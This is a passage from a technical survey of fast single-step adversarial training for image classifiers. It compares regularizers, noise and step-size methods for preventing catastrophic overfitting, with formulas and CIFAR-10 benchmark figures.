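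If the gradient's signs never change, every step picks the same corner and the attack ends there. If they do change, the corners partly cancel and the perturbation is shorter. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts measure this with the distortion ratio, the perturbation's Euclidean length divided by the maximum, ε√d. This has nothing to do with the boundary distortion that Kim's group measured. For a two-step attack,

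$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\varepsilon\sqrt d}=\sqrt{1-\frac{4n}{d}\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}$$

where n is the number of pixel values whose gradient changes sign after the first step, and γ is the weight of the second corner. With γ = 2/3 and a budget of 8/255, a pixel value that goes to +8 and then heads for −8 ends at −2.67. If 10% of values change sign, the ratio is 0.95, and if 30% do, it is 0.86.

Their general theorem expresses the ratio for any number of steps in terms of the cosines between the signed gradients along the attack's path, so the ratio is closely related to gradient alignment.

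In an FGSM run at 8/255, the ratio was high when robustness peaked at epoch 15 and dropped when the network collapsed around epoch 23. Collapsed networks always had more than 30% sign changes, whereas robust ones could have as few as 10%. A two-step attack revealed the difference even though it fooled the network on only 16% of images. The signal is useful for detection because it changes with the collapse, but the experiment does not show that it changes before the collapse or what causes the sign changes.

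Their training method measures the ratio on the first few batches of each epoch. If the ratio is above a threshold, the method halves the number of attack steps for the rest of the epoch, to a minimum of one, and if it is below, the method adds two steps. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this gave 45.09% accuracy under AutoAttack after 16.9 minutes of training, compared with 45.38% after 49.8 minutes for PGD-10.

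Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also reported large gains over single-step methods, with SSAT at 39.65%, GradAlign at 36.42% and FGSM-RS at 35.97%. These baselines look weak, though. Every network started from one already trained on clean images, and the GradAlign network scored 41.44% under PGD-50, about 6 points less than Andriushchenko and Flammarion had reported under a similar test. PGD-2 is a fairer comparison. It reached 44.12% in 15.3 minutes, so at this budget adapting the number of steps gained one point and took about 10% longer. The benefit was clearer at 16/255, where the adaptive method scored 29.57% under PGD-50, compared with 24.76% for PGD-2 and 31.29% for PGD-10.

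## Cheaper regularizers for single-step training, 2020 to 2024

GradAlign roughly triples FGSM training time because it needs double backpropagation. From 2020 onwards, several groups looked for penalties that prevent catastrophic overfitting with only ordinary forward and backward passes. Most of these penalties compare the network's outputs or its loss at a few points inside the perturbation budget. Researchers had proposed penalties on non-linearity before GradAlign, but to replace adversarial training rather than fix its single-step form.

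### CURE and LLR

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) trained a standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 for 20 more epochs on DeepFool examples. Its accuracy under PGD-20 at 4/255 rose from 0.2% to 56.9%, and the curvature of its loss fell sharply. One-step attacks also became almost as strong as multi-step ones, with accuracy at 61.0% under FGSM.

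To see why lower curvature might help, they approximated the loss near an image by a quadratic. Let g be the gradient, c the rise in loss that would change the network's answer, and ν the curvature, again measured as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The nearest adversarial example is then at least this far away, in Euclidean distance:

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

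With a gradient of length 1 and c = 1, this distance is close to 1 when ν is close to 0, 0.5 when ν is 4, and 0.33 when ν is 12. Larger gradients also shorten the distance, so low curvature is only part of what makes a network robust.

The group still did not know whether low curvature produced the robustness or was a by-product of adversarial training. They tested this by penalising curvature directly. Their method, CURE, estimates curvature from the change in the gradient over a short distance h along a direction z:

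$$\frac{1}{h^2}\,\big\|\nabla_x\ell(x+hz)-\nabla_x\ell(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Only a few of the Hessian's 3,072 eigenvalues were large, so a random direction z would mostly miss the curvature. CURE instead uses directions in which the loss is known to curve strongly. At 8/255, CURE reached 36.3% accuracy under PGD-20 with a ResNet-18 and 41.4% with a wider network, against 43.7% and 45.8% for multi-step adversarial training. The abstract's phrase "on par with adversarial training" overstates these results, which are 7.4 and 4.4 points lower, but they show that low curvature produces much of the robustness.

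Qin and colleagues followed in 2019 with LLR, which penalises the worst error of the straight-line prediction anywhere in the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big|\,\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)\Big|$$

It follows that, for every perturbation in the budget,

$$\ell(x+\delta)\;\le\;\ell(x)+\big|\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)\big|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

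If all three terms on the right are small, no perturbation can raise the loss much. LLR therefore penalises γ and the change in loss that the gradient predicts at the worst point. In principle this makes a network robust without training on adversarial examples, but finding that point takes a search much like PGD.

CURE and LLR both differentiate through image gradients, so they are as slow as GradAlign. In *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) added each to FGSM training on CIFAR-10, replacing LLR's search with a random point to save time. At 16/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.25% with CURE, 16.92% with LLR and 17.46% with GradAlign, so GradAlign had no clear advantage over the older penalties. PGD-10 training reached 24.77%.

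### GAT and NuAT

Sriramanan and colleagues dropped gradients from the penalty and used the network's outputs, the scores that it gives to each class. Their 2020 method, GAT, penalises the squared distance between the outputs for an image and for a perturbed copy:

$$\big\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_\theta(x)\big\|_2^2$$

GAT also adds this term to the attack, so the single step is meant to increase both the classification loss and the change in the outputs. The attack starts from a random corner of the budget because the distance and its gradient are both zero at the original image, so the term would not affect a step taken from there. The penalty requires one extra forward pass, for the unaltered image.

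NuAT, from 2021, applies a different measure of size to a whole batch. It puts the output differences into a matrix with one row per image and one column per class, and penalises the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Take two images and two classes, with differences

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

GAT's penalty is 25 for both A and B. The nuclear norm is 5 for A, where the outputs for both images shift in the same direction, and 7 for B, where they shift in different directions. For the same GAT penalty, NuAT therefore penalises a batch more when its outputs shift in different directions.

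Both methods work well at the usual budget and badly above it. Lin, Yu and Liu (2023), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, give CIFAR-10 figures from an earlier comparison, under PGD-50-10:

| Method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 50.98 ± 0.12% | 14.93 ± 9.26% | 1.25 ± 0.51% |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.33% | 17.54 ± 8.82% | 3.29 ± 0.87% |

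At 8/255, GAT and NuAT are as robust as the PGD-10 network that Lin's group trained (50.67%), but their clean accuracy is lower, at 76.75% for GAT and 73.22% for NuAT against 80.55%. Some of GAT's advantage over GradAlign may come from the attack used for evaluation. In a CIFAR-100 comparison by Tong, Jiang and colleagues, in *Taxonomy Driven Fast Adversarial Training*, GAT led GradAlign by 2.1 points under PGD-50 but by only 0.8 under AutoAttack.

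### FGSMPR

*Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared a network's outputs on FGSM and PGD-7 examples of the same images. The outputs stayed close early in training, then diverged rapidly when the network collapsed. The gap was stable under PGD-7 training. Their explanation was that FGSM training fits the FGSM examples and leaves the network's behaviour elsewhere in the perturbation budget undefined.

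Their method, FGSMPR, penalises this gap. It runs PGD-3 on m images from each batch and adds

$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f_\theta(x_i^{\text{FGSM}})-f_\theta(x_i^{\text{PGD}})\big\|_2$$

to the FGSM loss. They set m to 1, so a single multi-step example per batch was enough. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, after 200 epochs without early stopping, the results were:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-50-10 | Time (minutes) |
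|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 90.33% | 0.32% | 124 |
| Free, m = 8 | 82.32% | 46.07% | 62 |
| FGSMPR | 83.31% | 47.19% | 212 |
| PGD-7 | 84.75% | 47.99% | 493 |

FGSMPR nearly matched PGD-7 in less than half the time, but it took 71% longer than FGSM-RS. That is a large increase for three gradient steps on one image per batch, probably because graphics cards process single images inefficiently. Free training was only 1.1 points less robust and took less than a third as long. Xie and colleagues also tested larger budgets, but they used early stopping for every method, which would hide a collapse in robustness.

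### Abnormal adversarial examples

An attack step should raise the loss, but sometimes it lowers it, as in the one-pixel example used earlier. Lin and colleagues call a training image an abnormal adversarial example when this happens after the random start η, that is, when

$$\ell(x+\eta+\delta)<\ell(x+\eta).$$

They counted these abnormal examples in an FGSM-RS run on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, which collapsed at epoch 9. A few were present before then, and the loss surface around them was already less linear than around normal examples. Their number rose 19-fold at epoch 9 and peaked at epoch 10 at about 66 times its earlier level. Measured batch by batch, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero within 18 batches, while the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70. The change in outputs caused by the attack step also grew suddenly, one epoch earlier for abnormal examples than for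 normal ones.

Lin and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle in which a slightly distorted network produces a few abnormal examples, and training on them distorts it further, so it produces more. Removing abnormal examples from training delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, so training on them speeds up the collapse but is not its only cause. Abnormal examples also occur in multi-step training, which does not collapse at these settings.

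Their penalty, AAER, makes the network's behaviour on abnormal examples more like its behaviour on normal ones. For n abnormal examples in a batch of m, it is

$$\lambda_1\frac{n}{m}\Big(\lambda_2\,D+\lambda_3\max(V_{\text{abn}}-V_{\text{norm}},\,0)\Big)$$

where D is the average fall in loss over the abnormal examples, and the two V terms are the average squared changes in the outputs for abnormal and normal examples. With the group's settings for 8/255 (λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 2.5 and λ₃ = 1.5), suppose that 4 of 128 examples are abnormal, D is 0.5, and the V terms are 3 and 1. The penalty is then 0.03 × 4.25, or 0.13. With 64 abnormal examples, it would be 2.1.

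The count n is a whole number and has no useful gradient, so it can only scale the other terms. This fits the group's ablation at 16/255, where neither the count alone nor the loss term D alone prevented collapse. The output term alone gave 9.77% robust accuracy and 13.61% clean accuracy, so the model barely worked as a classifier. All three together reached 23.87% robust accuracy and 64.56% clean accuracy.

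AAER uses only outputs that FGSM-RS already computes, so it adds almost no time. The table gives accuracy under PGD-50-10 on CIFAR-10 after 30 epochs:

| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 46.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 11.0 |
| FGSM-RS + AAER | 46.14% | 32.17% | 23.87% | 11.2 |
| GradAlign | 47.77% | 34.87% | 27.90% | 36.1 |
| PGD-2 | 45.27% | 32.99% | 24.32% | 16.4 |
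| PGD-10 | 50.67% | 38.60% | 29.34% | 59.1 |

At 16/255, GradAlign's robust accuracy was 4 points higher than AAER's in this comparison, but it took more than three times as long. PGD-2 took about 50% longer than AAER, had similar robust accuracy, and scored 72.31% on clean images against AAER's 64.56%. PGD-2 is a less safe choice than these results suggest, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion found it unreliable at the same budget.

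AAER also avoided catastrophic overfitting at 32/255, but its robust accuracy was 10.62%, close to the 10% a classifier gets by always giving the same answer. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 5.37%. The penalty also needs tuning for each budget. Lin and colleagues set λ₂ and λ₃ separately each time, and at 16/255 catastrophic overfitting still occurred when they lowered λ₃ from 3.25 to 2.25.

### Counting flipped labels

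Tong's group sorted training images by whether the network classifies the clean image correctly and by what the attack does to the prediction. After the attack, some misclassified images keep the same wrong prediction, some get a different wrong one, and some get the correct one. The group calls this last outcome label flipping.

In their FGSM-RS run at 8/255, collapse came at epoch 91, and most misclassified images then flipped to the correct label. This helps explain how a collapsed network can be more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. Label flips are a narrower signal than abnormal examples. An image whose correct-class probability rises from 60% to 90% is abnormal by Lin and colleagues' definition, but its label does not flip because it was already correct.

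Tong and colleagues also varied which images they attacked during training. When they attacked only the misclassified images and left the rest clean, test accuracy fluctuated sharply. Their loss therefore gives more weight to images that the network classifies poorly. Like GAT, it adds the distance between clean and adversarial outputs to the usual loss, but it multiplies that distance by tanh(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class of the clean image. The weight is about 0.10 at p = 0.9 and 0.66 at p = 0.2.

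The full method also smooths the labels and starts each attack from a running average of earlier perturbations. It reached 56.85% accuracy under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the only budget evaluated. In the ablation, the new starting point alone prevented collapse. Training collapsed with the new loss alone and with the smoothed labels alone, so the ablation does not show that the penalty prevents collapse.

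### ELLE

Abad Rocamora and colleagues returned to the loss itself. A function is linear over a region exactly when, for any two points a and b in the region, its value at a point between them is the corresponding weighted average of its values at a and b. Their method, ELLE, tests this at random:

1. Compute the ordinary FGSM example.
2. Draw two random points a and b inside the budget around the image, and a random α between 0 and 1.
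3. Compute the loss at a, at b, and at c = (1 − α)a + αb.
4. Add λ times the squared error below to the FGSM loss, and update the weights.

$$E=\Big(\ell(c)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(a)-\alpha\,\ell(b)\Big)^2$$

In the one-pixel example, where moving the pixel by d changes the loss by d − 8d², let a = −0.2, b = 0.2 and α = 0.5. The loss changes by −0.52 at a and −0.12 at b, an average of −0.32, but it does not change at the midpoint, so the error before squaring is 0.32. Abad Rocamora and colleagues show that, for a smooth loss, this error is approximately α(1 − α)/2 times the size of the second derivative along the line from a to b, times the squared distance between them. Here the second derivative is −16 and the points are 0.4 apart, so the formula gives ⅛ × 16 × 0.16 = 0.32.

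ELLE measures curvature without computing an image gradient, and the weight update needs only ordinary backpropagation. However, it must process and store three more points per image. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a 30-epoch run took 6.29 minutes, against 5.06 for FGSM and 15.89 for GradAlign. The 24% increase over FGSM looks small for three extra points and probably depends on a graphics card with spare capacity.

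A variant, ELLE-A, applies the penalty only when it seems necessary. It starts with λ = 0, raises λ to its maximum whenever E is more than two standard deviations above its average so far, and otherwise multiplies λ by 0.99 after each batch. The idea came from noticing that, in the first 15 epochs, an FGSM-trained network had about ten times the linearity error of an ELLE-trained one without collapsing. At 8/255, ELLE-A raised AutoAttack accuracy from 42.78% to 44.32%, close to GradAlign's 44.66%.

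On CIFAR-10, ELLE avoided collapse at every budget up to 26/255 in runs of 30 and 200 epochs, and at 18/255, 22/255 and 26/255 in runs of 1,000 epochs. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 18.28% at 16/255 and 11.71% at 26/255, compared with 24.77% and 14.42% for PGD-10. The penalty can reduce robustness when there is no collapse to prevent. On ImageNet at 2/255, ELLE-A reached 41.49% accuracy under PGD-50-10, compared with 42.61% for plain FGSM training.

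ELLE's penalty, like GradAlign's, does not replace the attack. On SVHN at 12/255, ELLE reached 32.17% accuracy under PGD-20, but only 5.07% when trained with the penalty alone, without FGSM. This is evidence against the idea behind CURE and LLR that enforcing linearity could replace adversarial training.

### How the penalties fail

The table lists the largest budget at which each penalty has a reported CIFAR-10 result without collapse. The attacks differ, so the accuracies are not directly comparable.

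| Penalty | Acts on | Budget | Robust accuracy | Added cost over FGSM or FGSM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | Gradients | 16/255 | 18.25% (AutoAttack) | About 200% more time |
| LLR, random point | Gradients and loss | 16/255 | 16.92% (AutoAttack) | About 200% more time |
| GAT | Outputs | 8/255 | 50.98% (PGD-50-10) | One forward pass |
| NuAT | Outputs | 8/255 | 50.10% (PGD-50-10) | One forward pass |
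| FGSMPR | Outputs | 8/255 | 47.19% (PGD-50-10) | 71% more time |
| Taxonomy-driven, full method | Outputs | 8/255 | 56.85% (PGD-10) | One forward pass |
| AAER | Loss and outputs | 32/255 | 10.62% (PGD-50-10) | 2% more time |
| ELLE | Loss along a line | 26/255 | 11.71% (AutoAttack) | 24% more time |

Penalties on the gap between clean and perturbed outputs push the network towards being constant near each image, which is stricter than requiring it to be linear. But they compare outputs at only one perturbed point per image, so the loss can still bend sharply between that point and the image, or in another direction. Lin's group found the same weakness in adversarial logit pairing, an older penalty on the gap between clean and adversarial outputs. FGSM-RS with this penalty reached 46.59% accuracy under PGD-50-10 at 8/255 but only 0.02% at 12/255. FGSMPR avoids part of this problem because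 it uses PGD to choose its comparison point, but nobody has shown that it prevents collapse above 8/255.

GradAlign, which acts on gradients, has a different weakness at very large budgets. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained with it at 26/255 and a strong penalty (λ = 8), and the network ended up giving the same answer for every image. Its loss was then flat, so the linearity error correctly fell to nearly zero, but GradAlign's penalty rose to 1, the value for unrelated gradients. The penalty uses the cosine between gradients, which ignores their length, and the direction of a nearly zero gradient carries little information.

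ELLE does not have this problem, but a random line detects little of the loss's curvature in an image with 3,072 values. The CURE experiments showed that the loss curves strongly in only a few directions, and a random line is nearly perpendicular to all of them. This may be one reason ELLE needs a large λ, from 4,000 to 20,000 in most experiments. On CIFAR-10, training still collapsed at some budgets with λ = 1,000, while λ = 100,000 prevented collapse but reduced robustness at small budgets.

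To save memory, Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried measuring linearity along lines that end at the FGSM point. This also prevented collapse, but they constructed a nonlinear loss for which the measured error is zero. The loss consists of two flat pieces joined along a crease that passes through the FGSM point, so every line that ends there stays on one piece. ELLE can detect the nonlinearity because its random pairs of points can fall on opposite sides of the crease. However, Pan and Yao later found both ELLE and NuAT unstable in their benchmark.

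## Noise, clipping, step size and starting point, 2021 to 2026

Other groups kept the ordinary training loss and varied how much noise the one-step attack starts from, how far it steps, which pixel values it changes and whether it clips the perturbation. Most of these methods take about as long as FGSM-RS.

### N-FGSM

FGSM-RS draws its noise from inside the budget and clips the perturbation back into the budget after the gradient step. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues pointed out in *Make Some Noise* (2022) that clipping limits how much noise the attack can use. Suppose the budget is 8/255, the noise has changed a pixel value by +12 levels and the gradient is positive. The step takes the change to +20, and clipping brings it back to +8. Clipping the noise alone would also have given +8, so the gradient contributes nothing.

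Their method, N-FGSM, uses stronger noise and doesn't clip:

1. For every pixel value, draw noise η at random between −k and +k. The default is k = 2ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + η, and move every pixel value by a step α in the direction of the gradient's sign. The default is α = ε.
3. Train on the resulting image.

With a budget of 8/255, a pixel value can end up 24 levels from the original, three times the budget, and about half of the values exceed it. The group justified this by treating the noise as data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly altered copies of each image. Since the attack then applies to the altered copy, they saw no reason to clip around the original.

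Experiments on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 tested clipping and noise separately. With clipping, robust accuracy fell as the noise grew, because the gradient step had less effect on the final perturbation. For noise of up to 16 levels in either direction and a step of 8 levels, a calculation shows that clipping halves the step's average effect, from 8 levels to 4.

Without clipping, the result depended on the balance between noise and step size. The table gives accuracy under PGD-50-10:

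| Noise range | Step 6/255 | Step 8/255 | Step 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±4/255 | 44.14% | 47.93% | 0.00% |
| ±8/255 | 44.44% | 48.16% | 49.68% |
| ±16/255 | 44.44% | 48.12% | 49.77% |

Training collapsed with noise of ±8/255 and a step of 12/255, so longer steps need more noise. At this budget and the default step, noise of only ±4/255 was enough, and the stronger default noise matters mainly at larger budgets. Longer steps also reduced clean accuracy, which in one comparison fell from 80.58% to 76.49% as the step grew from 8/255 to 10/255. Gaussian noise with the same spread gave nearly identical results.

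### Longer perturbations without collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion had argued that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. N-FGSM lengthens it. If the gradient's sign is independent of the noise, the average squared change to a pixel value is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\delta_i^2]=\frac{k^2}{3}+\alpha^2=\frac{(2\varepsilon)^2}{3}+\varepsilon^2=\frac{7}{3}\,\varepsilon^2 .$$

The square root is about 1.53ε, compared with ε for FGSM and 0.89ε for FGSM-RS. N-FGSM's gradient step is exactly as long as that of plain FGSM, which collapses at 8/255. Length therefore doesn't explain why N-FGSM avoids collapse, even if one counts only the gradient step because the attack extrapolates from the noisy point, not the original image. A shorter perturbation can prevent collapse, as in the experiments with a step of 7/255, but it is not necessary.

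The broader claim that single-step training needs a nearly linear loss has more support. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around a test image at the end of training and found it close to linear for N-FGSM and GradAlign but badly distorted for FGSM and FGSM-RS. Noise therefore seems to keep the loss close to linear without an added penalty term. They linked this to older theory in which training with noise acts like a penalty on how quickly a network's outputs change. The plots cover only finished networks, so they can't show how the noise does this during training.

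Since N-FGSM trains on images outside the perturbation budget, its gains might come only from a larger training budget. The N-FGSM paper tested this by training other methods at 12/255 and attacking them at 8/255. FGSM-RS collapsed. GradAlign's robust accuracy rose from 48.14% to 50.60%, but its clean accuracy fell from 81.90% to 73.29%. N-FGSM trained at 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 80.58%, so its noise reduces clean accuracy much less than larger adversarial steps do.

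### N-FGSM against GradAlign

The main comparison used a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, with three seeds. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD-50-10. Training compute is the number of forward and backward passes relative to FGSM training, except for GradAlign, where it is the measured slowdown that Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported.

| Training method | Robust, 8/255 | Robust, 12/255 | Robust, 16/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Cost |
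|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 48.12% | 36.43% | 27.67% | 63.18% | 1 |
| GradAlign | 48.14% | 34.51% | 26.64% | 61.30% | 3 |
| PGD-2 | 49.58% | 38.13% | 9.60% | 64.81% | 1.5 |
| PGD-10 | 51.33% | 39.93% | 32.22% | 62.11% | 5.5 |

N-FGSM matched GradAlign at 8/255 and was slightly better at larger perturbations. Under AutoAttack, it led GradAlign by 1.8 points at 12/255 but by only 0.6 at 16/255, which is within the variation between seeds. PGD-10 training remained more robust than N-FGSM, and its lead grew from 3.2 points at 8/255 to 4.6 at 16/255. De Jorge and colleagues say PGD-10 takes ten times as much compute as N-FGSM, but they don't count the passes that update the weights.

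Timed runs broadly support N-FGSM's threefold speed-up over GradAlign. *ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues, 2021) reports 22.5 minutes for FGSM-RS, which needs the same number of passes as N-FGSM, and 87.9 minutes for GradAlign. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* reports 0.22 hours for FGSM-RS and 0.57 hours for GradAlign.

N-FGSM also needed less tuning. GradAlign's penalty strength changes with the perturbation budget, and its default value did not prevent collapse at 8/255 when de Jorge's group trained for longer than 30 epochs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had seen no collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs, so GradAlign's stability seems to depend on the training schedule. N-FGSM did not collapse on the long schedule, but robust overfitting lowered its accuracy from a peak of 48.48% to 36.56% at the end of training.

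N-FGSM's default noise did not always work. With a wide network at a budget of 16/255, N-FGSM needed double the default noise, 4ε. On SVHN with the same network, it used a reduced step of 8/255 at budgets of 10/255 and 12/255. On ImageNet at 6/255, N-FGSM reached 17.12% robust accuracy and FGSM-RS reached 16.49%, while FGSM collapsed.

Noise also worked well with the penalties that need less compute. At 16/255, replacing each method's usual attack with N-FGSM's raised robust accuracy from less than 4% to 27.87% for GAT and 29.19% for NuAT. Both penalties therefore remain useful at large perturbation budgets if something else prevents the collapse.

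### ZeroGrad

Golgooni and colleagues attributed collapse to gradient entries close to zero. Because FGSM uses only the sign of each entry, an entry that changes from +0.001 to −0.001 after a weight update flips its pixel's perturbation from +8/255 to −8/255. Robust networks tend to have many near-zero entries late in training, which would explain why collapse takes time to appear.

ZeroGrad follows FGSM-RS but zeroes the fraction q of each image's gradient entries that are smallest in magnitude before taking signs. The corresponding pixels stay at their random starting values. If the loss is linear, this weakens the attack very little. For gradient entries of 0.9, −0.4, 0.01 and −0.002, FGSM would raise the loss by 1.312ε. Without the two smallest entries, the increase is 1.3ε, or 99% of that.

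In an FGSM-RS run with a step of 2ε, the group found that the weights changed sharply in the epoch when the network collapsed. The perturbations for a fixed batch also changed abruptly between epochs, but not when the group discarded the smallest 35% of gradient entries. To support this, they argued mathematically that FGSM training can produce a huge weight update near a minimum, because the sign function jumps at zero. But the argument differentiates the perturbation with respect to the weights, whereas actual training treats the perturbation as fixed. The measurements are better evidence, but they don't show whether the unstable signs caused the collapse or resulted from it.

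On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ZeroGrad with q = 0.35 reached 47.55% under PGD-50-10 and 43.48% under AutoAttack. This matched GradAlign under PGD-50-10 and was about a point lower under AutoAttack. ZeroGrad took 22.6 minutes, almost the same as FGSM-RS. Its average perturbation was slightly smaller than FGSM-RS's at the recommended step size. However, no step size gave FGSM-RS the same robustness, so the smaller perturbation does not fully explain the gain.

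The right value of q depends on the data. SVHN needed q = 0.7, which the group attributed to its large areas of irrelevant background. They suggested starting with a low q and, whenever training collapses, returning to a saved network and continuing with a higher q. At larger budgets the method weakens the attack too much. In de Jorge's comparison, with q tuned for every budget, ZeroGrad never collapsed on CIFAR-10, but its robust accuracy at 16/255 was only 13.06%.

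A small gradient entry does not necessarily have an unstable sign, so the second method from Golgooni's group, MultiGrad, checks the signs directly. It computes the gradient at three random starting points and moves only the pixel values whose gradient signs agree at all three. MultiGrad reached 47.85% at 8/255 but took 43.9 minutes, and in de Jorge's tests some runs collapsed at 14/255 and above.

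### ATAS

Huang, Fan and colleagues, in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, asked which training images cause collapse. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM-RS, in a run that did not collapse, and ranked the images by their average gradient length during training. They then trained new networks on only the 20%, 30% or 40% of images with the smallest gradients, or the same percentages with the largest, using the same number of updates.

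With a step of 10/255 at a budget of 8/255, none of these networks collapsed. As the step grew, those trained on images with large gradients collapsed first. The images were ranked by gradient size in a run that did not collapse, so large gradients were not just a symptom of a collapse already in progress. When the group trained on the whole dataset with a step of 14/255, the loss surface became distorted first around the 10% of images with the largest gradients.

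Their method, ATAS, gives these images shorter steps. For image i in epoch j, it keeps a running average v of the squared length of the gradient g and sets the step size from it:

$$v_i^{\,j}=\beta\,v_i^{\,j-1}+(1-\beta)\,\|g_i^{\,j}\|_2^2,\qquad \alpha_i^{\,j}=\frac{\gamma}{c+\sqrt{v_i^{\,j}}}$$

On CIFAR-10, the group used β = 0.5 and c = 0.01, and chose γ so that γ/c = 16/255. The step is about 16/255 for an image with almost no gradient, 8/255 when √v is 0.01, and 4/255 when √v is 0.03. The rule needs no extra passes because the attack already computes the gradient.

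A short step from a random point cannot reach every part of the perturbation budget. ATAS therefore starts from each image's perturbation from the previous epoch, as the earlier method ATTA did, so that short steps can add up over several epochs. This matters because short steps alone do not always prevent collapse, as one-step DeepFool showed.

The CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, under AutoAttack, were:

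| Training method | ResNet-18 | Hours | WideResNet-28-10 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 42.95% | 0.22 | 0.00% | 1.67 |
| GradAlign | 43.44% | 0.57 | 39.44% | 3.82 |
| ATTA | 42.51% | 0.30 | 46.84% | 1.70 |
| ATAS | 45.38% | 0.30 | 48.72% | 1.63 |
| PGD-10 | 45.97% | 1.23 | 51.27% | 8.49 |

ATAS came within 0.6 points of PGD-10 on the smaller network in a quarter of the time. ATTA differs from ATAS only in using a fixed step, so the adaptive step accounts for ATAS's lead of 2 to 3 points over ATTA. ATTA did not collapse on the wide network either, which suggests that starting from earlier perturbations provided much of the stability at this budget.

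### Starting from earlier perturbations

An adversarial perturbation for one version of a network often works on the next version too. If the attack starts from an image's earlier perturbation, its single step resembles the latest step of a longer attack spread over several epochs. Jia, Zhang and colleagues compared three such starts in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), under the name FGSM-PGI:

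- **FGSM-BP** uses the perturbations from the previous batch, as Wong and colleagues had done.
- **FGSM-EP** uses the same image's perturbation from the previous epoch.
- **FGSM-MEP** uses a running average of the same image's gradients over all previous epochs.

FGSM-BP starts from perturbations computed for other images, as the same group noted in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023). None of the three methods needs extra gradients, but FGSM-EP and FGSM-MEP must store data for every training image. In Tong and colleagues' ablation, this kind of starting point alone prevented collapse.

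CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so storing one perturbation per image takes about 0.6 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. For ImageNet, with 1.28 million images at 224 × 224 pixels, it would take about 770 gigabytes. Huang's group cut this to about 16 gigabytes by shrinking each perturbation to 32 × 32 pixels for storage and enlarging it again before use. Training usually crops and flips images at random, so they applied the same crops and flips to the stored perturbations. They also reset the perturbations every few epochs.

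FGSM-UAP reduces the storage by starting from universal perturbations. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) defines a universal perturbation as a single change that makes a network misclassify most images. With one perturbation per class, CIFAR-10 needs 10 stored perturbations instead of 50,000. But a shared start cannot adapt to individual images. Starts computed from the correct labels can also carry information about those labels, and later methods try to remove this information.

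FGSM-PCO (Wang et al., 2024) computes new adversarial examples from earlier ones and trains on a mixture of the two, in proportions that depend on how the network performs on them. The older examples come from an earlier version of the network, so they may still be useful when the current gradients have become misleading. Ensemble adversarial training used a similar idea, taking examples from other networks.

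### SORA and epsilon overfitting

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues tested a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of many sizes, including negative ones, which move the image against the gradient. Its accuracy dropped sharply at steps of 2/255 and −6/255 but stayed high at 6/255 and −2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network has learned to resist perturbations of particular sizes. They argue that it arises when the training perturbations are fairly large and vary little in size or direction.

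This is close to the distortion that Kim and colleagues had found along the FGSM direction, with more emphasis on the lack of variety. De Jorge and colleagues supported that emphasis by multiplying FGSM-RS perturbations by random factors between 0 and 1. Training then avoided collapse at every budget they tried and gave better robustness than SSAT. Variety is not a complete explanation, though, because PGD training restricted to the corners of the budget did not collapse, while one-step DeepFool, whose step sizes vary, did. A fixed perturbation size seems harmful only when the single step misses the point of highest loss.

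SORA therefore estimates where that point is. Let g be the gradient, H the Hessian and p the sign of g. If the loss is quadratic, a step of size α along p changes it by

$$\alpha\,\|g\|_1+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\,p^{\top}Hp$$

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. When the loss bends downwards, this is largest at α = ‖g‖₁/(−pᵀHp). Computing H directly would be far too slow, but a gradient g′ measured after a small step α₀ along p contains the same information, because g′ = g + α₀Hp. Substituting this gives

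$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{\alpha_0}{1-p^{\top}g'/\|g\|_1}.$$

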